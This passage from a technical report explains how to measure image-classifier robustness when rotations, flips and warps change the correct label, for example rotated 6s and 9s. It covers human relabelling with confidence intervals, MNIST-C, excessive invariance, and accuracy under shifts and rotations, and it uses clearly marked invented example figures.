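4. Collect five answers per image from practised readers, and leave out anyone who fails on a few obvious images.
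5. Count the label as preserved if at least four of the five give the original class.
6. For each class, plot the share of preserved labels against the strength, and set the limit just before the curve falls below an acceptable level.

Step 5 requires four answers out of five because a simple majority would often pass doubtful images. If 60 percent of readers would give an image its original label, three or more of five raters will do so 68 percent of the time, but four or more will do so only 34 percent of the time.

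For each flip, the result is a single percentage per class.

### A worked example

To estimate a share p to within a margin m at 95 percent confidence, a study needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

images. If the tester expects about 90 percent of labels to survive and wants a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139. Suppose that the tester takes 140 images of a 6 at each of four angles and gets these invented results:

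| Angle | Label preserved | Another digit | No agreement | Share preserved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 138 | 0 | 2 | 98.6% | 94.9–99.6% |
| 30° | 136 | 0 | 4 | 97.1% | 92.9–98.9% |
| 60° | 129 | 1 | 10 | 92.1% | 86.5–95.6% |
| 90° | 80 | 18 | 42 | 57.1% | 48.9–65.0% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which remains reliable when p is close to 100 percent:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

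If the tester requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 90 percent, the limit for 6s is 30 degrees. At 60 degrees the measured share is above 90 percent, but the true share could be as low as 86.5 percent. Testing 45 degrees as well would narrow the range between 30 and 60 degrees.

Smaller samples make the true rate much less certain. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) had human annotators check 25 generated MNIST images per setting. The number of valid images ranged from 11 to 20. By the same formula, even the best result is compatible with a true rate from 61 to 91 percent.

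The n in these formulas is the number of images, not the number of answers, because five answers about one image are not independent. *Semantic Apertures* reports an interval of 65.4 to 74.1 percent, a margin of more than 4 points. Treating its 2,550 answers as independent would give a margin of about 1.8 points.

With ten digits, four angles and five raters, the example needs 28,000 answers. Kaufmann and colleagues paid 5 cents for an answer that took about 4 seconds. At that rate, the example would cost $1,400 and take about 31 hours of raters' time.

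Even so, the study may be too coarse for comparing very good classifiers. Simard's best network misread only 0.4 percent of ordinary MNIST digits, and an uncertainty of several percentage points in the labels would hide differences that small. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of labels changed, a tester must find no changes in about 300 images for each class and strength.

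The published results should include the "no agreement" column along with the limit. At 90 degrees, that column contains 42 of the 140 images, more than twice as many as the readers agreed were a different digit. Publishing all five answers for each image lets other testers apply a stricter rule, or give a classifier partial credit in proportion to the number of readers who gave the same answer.

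## Excluding, relabelling or separately scoring the label-changing cases

Once readers have found which deformed images changed class, the tester has to decide what to do with them, because leaving them in the test with their old labels can reverse the ranking of two classifiers.

### What the old labels do to a score

The 10,000 MNIST test images include 958 sixes and 1,009 nines. Suppose a tester rotates every image by 180 degrees but keeps the stored labels. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every 6 then reads as a 9 and every 9 as a 6, and that people still recognise the other eight digits upside down. The display table suggests that this last assumption is less certain for 3, 4 and 7, and a later step drops it for them.

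If the images are rotated 180 degrees but keep their original labels, a classifier that correctly names every digit as it now appears is marked wrong on all 1,967 of the 6s and 9s and scores 80.3 percent. A classifier that gives each rotated image the same answer as the upright one scores 100 percent, provided it was perfect on upright digits. With corrected labels, the first classifier scores 100 percent and the second scores 80.3 percent.

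The same effect appears in Rotated MNIST, a standard benchmark that turns digits through the full 360 degrees. It has 50,000 test images, according to *Polar Transformer Networks* (2017). If the angles are evenly spread, half of the 6s and 9s, or about 10 percent of all images, are more than 90 degrees from upright. Someone who read those digits as they appear could not score much above 90 percent. Yet *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (Romero and Lohit, 2021) reports about 99.2 percent for several networks. These networks must be using details of the handwriting to recover the original digit. That can be useful, but it is a different skill from reading a turned digit as people do.

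Some researchers count it as an error when a network reads a rotated 6 as a 9. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) uses ten classes of synthetic digits and describes confusion between 6 and 9 as a natural way for accuracy to fall as the angle grows. Its test set has 1,000 images per class at each angle, so at a half turn, any network that correctly read the upside-down 6s as 9s and the 9s as 6s would be marked wrong on 2,000 of the 10,000 images.

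### The remedies compared on the same images

A third, more realistic classifier, trained only on upright digits, helps in comparing the remedies. Its training images resemble upside-down 6s and 9s, but not upside-down 4s and 7s. Suppose it labels 1,800 of the 1,967 upside-down 6s and 9s as the digit they now look like, 67 as the original digit and 100 as some other digit. It gets 4,820 of the remaining 8,033 images right, and only 420 of those correct answers are for 3s, 4s or 7s. When the rotation is only 30 degrees, suppose it gets 9,600 of the 10,000 images right. All these figures are invented.

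| Treatment | Images scored | Reader | Blind classifier | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old labels | 10,000 | 80.3% | 100% | 48.9% |
| Drop the half turn | 0 | no score | no score | no score |
| Turn by 30 degrees instead | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Drop the 6s and 9s | 8,033 | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Relabel the 6s and 9s | 10,000 | 100% | 80.3% | 66.2% |
| Accept 6 or 9 for both | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 66.9% |
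| Relabel, and expect "no digit" for 3, 4 and 7 | 10,000 | 69.8% | 50.1% | 62.0% |

Relabelling is the only treatment that gives the reader a score of 100 percent and the blind classifier a lower one. Three other treatments give both 100 percent, so they remove the unfair penalty but cannot reveal the blind classifier's fault.

**Dropping the transformation** takes no extra work and cannot produce a wrong label, but it discards the 8,033 images that would have made a fair test. It makes most sense for a transformation like the horizontal flip, which preserves only three of the ten digits on a seven-segment display.

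**Limiting the range** works for rotations and warps but not for flips. A 6 turned by 90 degrees is halfway to a 9, so any limit below 90 degrees keeps the two digits apart. *Polar Transformer Networks* describes two versions of MNIST with limited rotations. One allows up to 90 degrees either way, so the ranges for 6 and 9 just meet. The other allows up to 45 degrees, which leaves a gap of 90 degrees between the most tilted 6 and the most tilted 9. Readers may become unsure which digit they are seeing well before 90 degrees, so 90 degrees is only an upper bound on the limit. Limiting the range also means that the test doesn't show how the classifier performs at larger angles.

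**Dropping the affected classes** is common. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) describes experiments on photographs of house numbers that left out 6s and 9s, which are usually indistinguishable when rotated. Rotation still raised an ordinary network's error from 2.09 to 5.39 percent, and the error of a network designed to handle rotation from 2.85 to 3.96 percent. Confusion between 6s and 9s cannot explain either increase.

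Removing only one of the two classes leaves part of the problem in place. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) leaves out the 9s because they resemble upside-down 6s. This removes the class that 6s could be confused with, but the test still includes upside-down 6s, which look like 9s. The half turn now destroys their label instead of changing it to another class in the test.

Removing a class can also change the results for the others. *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023) tested two methods that group rotated MNIST digits without labels. Accuracy was low for 6 and 9, and it rose significantly for both methods when the experimenters removed the 9s. Accuracy on the 2s also improved. A score on nine classes is therefore not comparable with a score on ten, even for the digits in both tests.

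**Accepting either label** suits images that people read differently, such as a 6 lying on its side. If every rotated 6 and 9 is scored this way, the results can't distinguish a classifier that reads the digit as it now appears from one that ignores the rotation and gives the original label. Guessing also becomes easier, since two of the ten answers count as right.

**Expecting "no digit"** is the strict treatment for label-destroying cases. If readers reject upside-down 3s, 4s and 7s, 3,020 more images have no correct answer among the ten classes. A classifier that must always choose a digit gets all of them wrong, so even the reader falls to 69.8 percent. This is fair only to classifiers that can decline to answer. Many can, through a confidence threshold, but the score then depends on the threshold as well as the classifier.

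### Relabelling by rule or by people

The simplest way to relabel is to apply one rule to a whole class. *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* (2024) does this in MNIST67-180, a small data set of 6s and 7s and copies of them rotated by 180 degrees. The rotated 6s are labelled 9, and the rotated 7s are still labelled 7. Romero and Lohit built a similar set from 6s rotated to all angles, with the label 6 up to 90 degrees in either direction and 9 beyond that. The relation between 6 and 9 can also replace missing labels. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), networks have to learn the digit 6 from unlabelled images, using the rule that an image is a 6 if its copy rotated by 180 degrees is read as a 9.

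Such rules are easy to apply and repeatable, but they don't account for differences between individual images. A network that scores 100 percent on a rule-based test has learned the rule, which may not match what people see.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found that automatic labels can be badly wrong. They used a program that redraws parts of MNIST digits to turn them into other digits, and had ten people label 500 of the results. When they trained a network further on such images using the program's labels, its accuracy on the ordinary MNIST test fell from 99.9 to 7.9 percent. When they used the most common human label for each image instead, accuracy fell only to 95.0 percent.

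For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three people labelled 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 photographs that had fooled a leading network. They also labelled the unaltered version of each one, so photographs that the alteration spoiled can be separated from those that people misread anyway. As members of the research group, the three knew the classes well but were not independent.

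Having people relabel the half-turned MNIST digits is affordable. At the ImageNet-UA study's rates of 5 cents and 4 seconds per answer, collecting five answers for each of the 1,967 images (9,835 in total) would cost about $490 and take 11 hours of raters' time. The tester should still have raters check a sample of the other digits, because the list of affected classes is an assumption.

### Why classifiers must face the same images

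The ordinary classifier makes the same predictions on the same half-turned images in most rows of the table, yet its score ranges from 48.9 to 66.9 percent. If one research group dropped the 6s and 9s and another relabelled them, their readers might conclude that a classifier scoring 66.2 percent was better than one scoring 60.0 percent, even though the two were identical.

A less obvious version of the problem arises when testers score each classifier only on the images it got right before the deformation. Suppose classifier A is right on 9,900 upright digits and keeps 8,910 of those answers after the deformation, while B is right on 8,000 and keeps 7,360. B scores 92 percent and A scores 90, although A keeps 1,550 more correct answers, because B's score covers only the easier images. Testers can avoid this by fixing one list of images before running any classifier and using it for all of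 them. The list should be based on people's answers, because one based on a classifier's errors would favour some classifiers over others.

### How the makers of MNIST-C chose their images

MNIST-C is a fixed, published set of altered test images, so every classifier tested on it sees the same ones. Mu and Gilmer started with 31 types of alteration from earlier research and kept 15. They had four criteria:

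- The alteration should lower the accuracy of several kinds of classifier.
- It should leave the meaning of the image unchanged for a person.
- It should be something a classifier could plausibly meet in use.
- The set as a whole should be broad, without alterations that look alike or cause the same failures.

To apply the last criterion, they trained networks on various combinations of the 31 alterations and looked for groups of alterations on which the networks had very similar accuracy. They chose a strength for each alteration that lowered accuracy but, judging by eye, preserved the content.

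Rotation, shift, scaling and shear are the four deformations among the 15 alterations in the main set. Mu and Gilmer include no flips in either the main set or the list of alterations they left out. They left out an elastic transform without giving a specific reason. They describe it as a random affine map applied to each square patch of the image, whereas the name usually refers to moving pixels by smoothed random displacements. The appendix gives the number of omitted alterations as 16 but lists only 15. The code covers all 31, so a tester can add the elastic transform, but would have to check that the transformed images still match their labels.

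Choosing alteration strengths that lower accuracy carries some risk of changing labels. Mu and Gilmer examined a simple network's errors and found that a majority were on images a person could easily read. They also published random samples of these errors for each alteration in the main set. The finding is reassuring about the set as a whole, but some of the remaining errors may be on doubtful images, which matter when comparing two good classifiers.

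### RotOutBench: new labels by rule

RotOutBench, the benchmark in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, consists mainly of images whose labels change. Wang and colleagues compute each string's new label by replacing each character with its turned counterpart and reversing the order, so "6b" becomes "q9". The strings use only characters that have a clear reading when turned, apparently b, d, p, q, 6 and 9. The set contains all six single characters, all 36 pairs, and 100 strings each of three, four and five characters. Scripts and a manual check confirm that the images match the computed labels.

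The best vision-language model scored 6.14 percent at predicting how a string reads after a half turn. This score should be compared with what a model would get by simply repeating the visible string, because some strings read the same after a half turn. In "69", for example, each digit turns into the other and the two swap places. Six of the 36 pairs have this property, as would about three of the 100 four-character strings if they were chosen at random. Repeating the visible string would therefore be right about 2.6 percent of the time, and eight of the nine models did no better.

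Stating the rule in the question did not help; the best result was then 3.22 percent. The models also failed when they received the strings as plain text, so vision is not the only difficulty. Testers are therefore better off using a program to apply the rule.

No such rule exists for pictures. RotOutBench also contains 68 pictures that show something different upside down. Two people reviewed each one, settled disagreements by discussion and removed pictures that had no stable second reading.

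### Experiments on excessive invariance

Relabelled images can also form a separate test of whether a classifier changes its answer when it should. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that failure to do so is widespread in neural networks. On both MNIST and ImageNet, they could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations.

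A test of stability misses the fault even in an extreme case. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen et al., 2019) considers a classifier that gives the same answer to every image. The classifier is useless, but it is perfectly stable because no alteration can change its answer.

Their second example is a classifier that tells whether a point lies on the inner or the outer of two spheres in a space with 500 coordinates. It ignores ten of the coordinates but still gets nearly 100 percent on ordinary test points. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere until the classifier's answer changes, although the class has not. An attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing the ignored coordinates, and the answer stays the same. Each attack fails when it starts from the other sphere, so a tester who tried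 only one would miss the errors that the other finds.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the experiments on MNIST. They changed pixel values instead of moving content, but used small deformations to find the changes:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8. Turn, shift, slant and resize the training images of all other digits, by amounts small enough to keep their labels (for example, rotations of up to 20 degrees).
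2. Choose the result that is closest to the 8 pixel by pixel, such as a 3.
3. Find the pixels where the two images differ strongly and group them into clusters.
4. Copy different combinations of clusters into the 8, and use a generative network to pick out the most convincing digit.

The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. A simpler method shifted every pixel's value towards the other digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4, where 1 is the difference between blank and full ink.

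Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A label counted as changed if at least 70 percent agreed on a new one. By this measure, the first method changed 55 of 100 labels. The same passage lists 34 images that kept their label and 18 without agreement, so the three counts add up to 107. The 2019 text gives 48 changed labels, which makes the total 100, although its table also lists 55. The simpler method changed 21 labels at a limit of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, and 88 percent of those changed class.

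On the images that the first method had changed, an ordinary network gave the new label 80 percent of the time. Five classifiers designed to resist small alterations did so 27 to 58 percent of the time. The 2019 version reports 54 percent for its ordinary network, slightly less than the best of the resistant ones, so the size of the gap depends on which ordinary network is the baseline. A cleaner comparison used the same network trained to resist increasingly large alterations, and it agreed with people less as it became more resistant.

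One classifier had a certificate, a proof that at least 87 percent of its answers on the MNIST test set were correct and would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images at that limit, it matched the original labels 96 percent of the time but people's labels only 63 percent. On the hand-altered images, it matched people's labels 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but the range it covers includes images that have changed class. A certificate for rotations of up to 180 degrees would have the same defect for 6s and 9s.

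### Should label-changing images be a second test?

The argument in favour is that ordinary test images do not reliably reveal excessive invariance. The classifier that Lawrence and colleagues trained on rotated digits did well on upright images despite this fault. Romero and Lohit's test with 6s at all angles exposes it. Networks with full rotation symmetry scored 50.0 percent, no better than guessing, while networks whose symmetry could be partly relaxed scored 100.0 percent. With the old labels, every image in that test would be labelled 6, and a network that always answered 6 would have scored 100 percent.

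One objection to relabelling is that the user may not want the new label. If a form is scanned upside down, a 6 on it should still be read as 6. A complete system can work out the orientation from the rest of the page, but test images of single digits lack that evidence. The tester therefore has to decide whether the task is to name the visible digit or to recover what the writer wrote. If the task is to recover what the writer wrote, the original labels are right, but some images contain too little information for anyone to answer.

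The second test may add little when a classifier was trained on upright digits, because such a classifier treats an upside-down 6 that looks like a 9 much like any other 9. The test is most informative for classifiers that have built-in symmetry, were trained on deformed images or have a certificate, because these may have become too invariant.

Human labelling is also expensive and can be ambiguous. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, people did not agree on a label for 18 of 100 altered digits. Human labels are still difficult to avoid, because they also prove that finding a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images. Most of their numerical evidence comes from MNIST, which they chose because it was the only dataset on which classifiers had become strongly resistant to alterations.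 They expect the same conflict with photographs but did not measure it there.

On balance, the second test is worth running for any classifier that is supposed to be invariant, provided that its score stays separate. Rauter and colleagues show what happens when the two scores are merged. They compared three versions of a network:

| Training | Original label kept, when the class is unchanged | New label given, when the class has changed |
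|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| On altered images of unchanged class | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| On both kinds of altered image | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The second network does best on a combined test if less than 43 percent of the images are label-changing. The third does best between 43 and about 90 percent, and the ordinary network does best above that. The ranking would therefore depend on the mixture the tester chose. Rauter and colleagues recommend reporting the result on label-changing images alongside ordinary robustness.

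A single percentage is not enough for the second test either, because a classifier can be wrong in two ways. It can give the old label, which is excessive invariance, or a label that is neither old nor new, which is an ordinary mistake. On the 1,967 images of 6s and 9s rotated by 180 degrees, the invented ordinary classifier gives the new label to 91.5 percent, the old label to 3.4 percent and another digit to 5.1 percent. The blind classifier gives the old label to all of them.

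### Choosing a treatment and reporting it

| What readers say about the deformed images | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Nearly all keep their label | Score them with the stored labels |
| Labels change only beyond a certain strength | Set a limit for each class and use stronger deformations only in the second test |
| Some classes change to another class, and readers agree | Leave them out of the main score, relabel them and report them as a second test |
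| Some classes change, but nobody can relabel them | Drop those classes for every classifier |
| Readers divide between two classes | Accept either answer or give partial credit, and report these images separately |
| The images belong to no class | Leave them out of accuracy, and report how often a classifier declines to answer if it can |
| Few images keep their label | Drop the transformation |

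A report on the test should include:

- whether the task is to name what is visible or to recover what was written
- the treatment chosen for each class and transformation, and who or what assigned any new labels
- the number of images in each class before and after exclusions, with a published list of those used
- whether the classifiers could still answer with a dropped class, and whether they had trained on it
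- accuracy on the label-preserving images, for every classifier on the same list
- for label-changing images, the shares of new, old and other answers
- the score with the stored labels and no exclusions, so that others can compare it with earlier results

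## How accuracy falls on shifted, rotated, flipped and warped images

Once the correct labels for the deformed images are settled, a tester can measure how often a classifier gets them right. To measure average-case accuracy, the tester fixes the deformations in advance or draws them at random, without regard to the classifier's answers. This estimates performance on ordinary tilted or off-centre pictures. An adversary who picks the worst rotation for each image can push accuracy much lower.

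### Accuracy at each strength

*Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (2022) reports how four standard ImageNet classifiers performed on rotated photographs. Two of them, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, are convolutional networks. The other two, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, are vision transformers, which split an image into square patches and relate the patches to one another.

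| Rotation | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 76.1% | 78.3% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| 5° | 75.5% | 77.8% | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| 10° | 74.5% | 77.1% | 74.4% | 76.8% |
| 25° | 69.4% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 72.8% |
| 45° | 60.9% | 65.9% | 59.9% | 64.8% |
| 90° | 49.7% | 53.4% | 46.5% | 51.5% |

At angles of 10 degrees or more, rotating the photographs in the opposite direction changed these figures by less than half a percentage point. The ranking of the classifiers depends on the angle. ViT-B/16 is 0.4 points ahead of ResNet-50 at 5 degrees, level with it at 10 and 3.2 points behind at 90.

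Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, found larger reversals when they added noise to MNIST digits at ten strengths. They trained a pool of small networks with more than 20 methods. The networks that did best at strength 4 lost more than 10 percent in average accuracy at strength 5, and networks that did well under mild noise often did worse than others under strong noise. Rankings can also change as other alterations, including deformations, get stronger, and a published curve of accuracy at each strength lets readers see where this happens.

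The phrase "rotations of up to 25 degrees" is also ambiguous. ResNet-50 scores 69.4 percent when every image is rotated by exactly 25 degrees. If the angles are instead spread evenly between 0 and 25 degrees, linear interpolation between the measured points gives an average of about 73.3 percent, which is higher because it includes smaller rotations.

The strongest distortions can produce images that nobody could label. Shifting photographs sideways by 5 percent of their width lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, and shifting them by 25 percent lowers it by about 5. A 50 percent shift lowers it by 28 to 29 points, but it also removes half of each picture, sometimes including the object. ResNet-50 is 4.7 percent accurate on photographs shrunk to a fifth of their width and height, which makes them about 45 pixels wide. People might make some of these errors too.

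### Counting changed answers

Accuracy compares answers with labels. Consistency compares a classifier's answers with each other, before and after the deformation. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, define it for shifts as

consistency = average of [f(T(x)) = f(x)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ, and the average runs over images x and random shifts T. The same definition works for rotations and warps.

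Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 images. After a warp, 40 of its right answers become wrong, 15 wrong answers become right, and 10 wrong answers change to other wrong answers. Accuracy falls 2.5 points, from 90 to 87.5 percent, but 65 answers have changed, so consistency is 93.5 percent. Much of the instability doesn't show up in accuracy because corrections cancel some of the new errors.

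Consistency is easy to measure on new photographs because it needs no labels. However, when a transformation changes an image's label, a classifier that wrongly keeps its prediction the same gets a higher consistency score. Testers should therefore compute consistency only on images whose labels people have confirmed, and report it alongside accuracy.

### Errors relative to a baseline

Some alterations are harder than others, and a plain average lets the hardest ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich dealt with this by dividing each classifier's errors by those of a fixed baseline classifier. Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026), in *uTHCD-C*, use the same approach for handwritten Tamil characters, with 156 classes and 753 writers. For each kind of alteration, they compute

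corruption error = (sum of the classifier's error rates at five strengths) / (sum of the baseline's error rates at the same strengths)

and then average the results over ten kinds. The baseline, a network called VGG16-BN, scores 1 by definition. The best of the other networks, ConvNeXt, scored 0.75, and the worst, MnasNet, scored 1.85.

Only one of the ten alterations is a deformation, an elastic warp that moves content by at most 1 to 6 pixels in images 64 pixels wide. The "scale" alteration resizes an image and then restores its original size, so it can blur a character but does not change its size. The average of 0.75 therefore mostly reflects the effects of noise, blur and lost detail.

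Mu and Gilmer also report a version that subtracts the errors a classifier makes on unaltered images:

relative corruption error = (classifier's error on altered images − its error on clean images) / (the same difference for the baseline).

A network trained to resist malicious changes in pixel values has an error rate of 1.55 percent on clean MNIST digits and 8.55 percent on rotated ones, an increase of 7.00 percentage points. The baseline's error rate rises from 0.78 to 6.27 percent, an increase of 5.49 points. Rotation therefore increases the first network's error rate by 28 percent more points than the baseline's.

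The ratio can become very large when an alteration barely raises the baseline's error. Brightening the images adds only 1.90 points to the baseline's error but 88.09 points to the other network's, a ratio of 46. The network's ratio averages 5.79 over all 15 alterations in MNIST-C, and brightness alone contributes more than half of that. Over the four deformations, the ratio averages only 1.23, so 5.79 is a poor measure of how badly the network handles rotated and shifted digits.

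### Scores per class

An overall figure can also hide a class that fails. Suppose two classifiers read digits after the same elastic warp, with equal numbers of each digit:

| | 7s | Each other digit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Classifier B | 49% | 99% | 94% |

These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally. Classifier B misreads about half of the 7s and still matches A's overall accuracy. A failure on one class is easier to miss when there are more classes. Always getting one class wrong lowers a classifier's overall accuracy by at most about 0.6 percentage points with the 156 Tamil characters, and by 0.1 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

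A tester should publish the accuracy of every class, or at least of the worst few, along with the wrong answers the classifier gave. If it called most of the misread 7s 1s, for instance, the warp may have changed their correct label from 7 to 1.

Per-class scores are imprecise when each class has few images. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, or 50 per class. If a classifier gets 80 percent of 50 photographs right, the 95 percent margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Among 1,000 such classes, some will look bad by chance, so the worst ones are worth checking on additional photographs.

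### MNIST-C and what came after it

Mu and Gilmer published MNIST-C in 2019 and tested a simple convolutional network on it. The network correctly classified 99.22 percent of clean digits, 93.73 percent of rotated digits and only 56.33 percent of shifted digits. They also tested five networks that other researchers had designed to resist small malicious changes in pixel values. Three are ordinary convolutional networks with special training. The other two, a capsule network and ABS, which models how each digit generates an image, have different designs.

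| Accuracy (%) | Simple network | Specially trained network | Capsule network | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.22 | 98.45 | 99.39 | 98.99 |
| Sheared | 97.68 | 97.36 | 98.37 | 97.50 |
| Scaled | 96.01 | 91.91 | 96.26 | 86.19 |
| Rotated | 93.73 | 91.45 | 93.51 | 91.66 |
| Shifted | 56.33 | 60.36 | 63.73 | 50.24 |
| Average of the four deformations | 85.9 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 81.4 |
| Published average | 91.21 | 78.86 | 77.60 | 82.46 |

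On the published average, which covers the clean images and all 15 alterations, all five defences did worse than the simple network, and the capsule network did worst. The capsule network did best on the four deformations, but low accuracy on fog, stripes and brightness (between 16 and 31 percent) pulled down its average. This result suggests that resistance to pixel changes does not bring general robustness, but it is weak evidence about deformations.

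Later results show that the low score of 56.33 percent on shifted digits came largely from training. Mu and Gilmer's simple network scored 99.07 percent on shifted digits after further training on such digits. In *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023), a network trained on randomly shifted digits misread only 2.45 percent of the shifted images in MNIST-C and 4.80 percent of the rotated ones. Its average error was 2.9 percent on the four deformations but 49 percent on the other 11 alterations, so a classifier that handles deformations well can still fail badly on alterations such as fog.

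Comparing accuracy with older figures also requires testing on the same images. *RECAP* (2026) uses the name MNIST-C for a different set from Mu and Gilmer's. Its set has five strengths of each alteration and includes snow and frost, which Mu and Gilmer left out.

### Why a shift of one pixel can change the answer

Common convolutional networks are sensitive to small shifts, even though a convolution treats every part of the picture alike. Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed this in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* In one experiment, they shrank 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 100 pixels on the shorter side, placed each at a random position on a black background and moved it by a single pixel. ResNet-50's predicted class changed for 20 or 29 percent of the photographs, depending on which software library supplied the trained network. With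 ordinary crops, which look more like the training pictures, it changed for 6 or 14 percent.

Such changes barely affect accuracy. In the 2022 tests, moving photographs sideways by 2 percent of their width, or four to five pixels, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.2 points. Most of the changed answers must either have been wrong already or have balanced each other out.

Azulay and Weiss trace part of the problem to subsampling. Most networks save computing time by keeping only some of a layer's values, often every second one. Suppose a filter responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre. If the network keeps the values at even-numbered positions, it detects an eye at pixel 40 but misses one at pixel 41. The subsampling factors multiply over successive layers. In InceptionResNetV2, the overall factor is 60, so exact invariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels both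 horizontally and vertically, or one in 3,600 shifts.

Signal processing has a standard remedy, which is to blur before subsampling. Blurring spreads each response over several positions, so that some of it survives whichever positions the network keeps. This works when every step is linear, but networks also contain nonlinear steps, such as setting low values to zero. Azulay and Weiss give a small example:

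| Step | Original signal | Signal shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Set values below 5 to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |

After the third step, both rows add up to 8, so a network that sums the values cannot distinguish them. After the fourth, the sums differ, at 0 and 6. Networks with built-in blurring still changed their answers for about 15 percent of the small photographs on a black background. On CIFAR-10, a network without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as a similar network with it, but this approach takes too much computation for large photographs.

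According to Azulay and Weiss, training on randomly cropped photographs teaches a network to ignore shifts only in pictures like those in the training set, which are very alike because of photographers' habits. Almost all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for example, appear in close-up with the face in the centre. Azulay and Weiss scored how typical each test photograph was by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. One-pixel shifts hardly ever changed the network's answer for the most typical photographs, but changed it up to about 30 percent of the time for the least typical. A test on well-framed photographs may therefore overstate how stable a classifier will be on pictures from a security camera.

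The borders of the image also matter. Some newer networks are guaranteed to give the same answer after a cyclic shift, in which the column of pixels that leaves on the right reappears on the left. The guarantee does not cover a slight turn of a real camera, which removes one column and brings a new one into view on the other side.

### One-pixel shifts of large pretrained models

Shifman and Weiss tested whether very large training sets had made classifiers robust to small shifts. They tested OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2, trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. They also tested ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet in the usual way, and AFC, a network built to be invariant to cyclic shifts. To imitate a camera movement, they took a crop 224 pixels wide from a photograph 256 pixels wide and then moved the crop by one pixel. They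 used 1,000 photographs in which the object stayed in view.

| Network | Accuracy | Same label, random shift | Same label, worst shift | Same nearest neighbour, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 65.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 89.8% |

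The last column concerns the network's internal description of an image, not its label. Shifman and Weiss found which of 1,300 other images in the same class had the most similar description, then checked whether the worst-case one-pixel shift changed the result. It did for 38 percent of the photographs with DINOv2 and 43 percent with OpenCLIP. They round this to about 40 percent in their summary, which is easy to misread as the share of changed labels. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for only 2.4 percent of the photographs.

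Sorting photographs into classes depends on the label a model assigns, while image search depends on the model's internal description of the picture. Larger training sets gave no clear advantage in the stability of either, since ConvNeXt-L was slightly more stable than both OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Transformers also subsample the picture, because they divide it into patches that do not overlap. Shifman and Weiss say this is why DINOv2's confidence rises and falls regularly as the picture moves.

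They also propose a remedy that requires no retraining. A program scores every possible crop of the picture by a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring one to the classifier. After a one-pixel shift, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the program usually picks the same one. A 150-pixel crop has 107 possible positions along each axis of a 256-pixel picture. If the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that no one-pixel shift can change the choice is at least (105/109)², or 93 percent. In the experiments, this method raised DINOv2's figure in the last column from 62 to about 95 percent but lowered its accuracy by about 1.5 points. The guarantee weakens as the shifts get larger.

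### Horizontal and vertical flips of photographs

The 2022 tests on ImageNet also included both flips:

| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flipped | 76.1% | 78.3% | 76.6% |
| Horizontal flip | 75.9% | 78.3% | 76.5% |
| Vertical flip | 51.6% | 54.1% | 46.9% |

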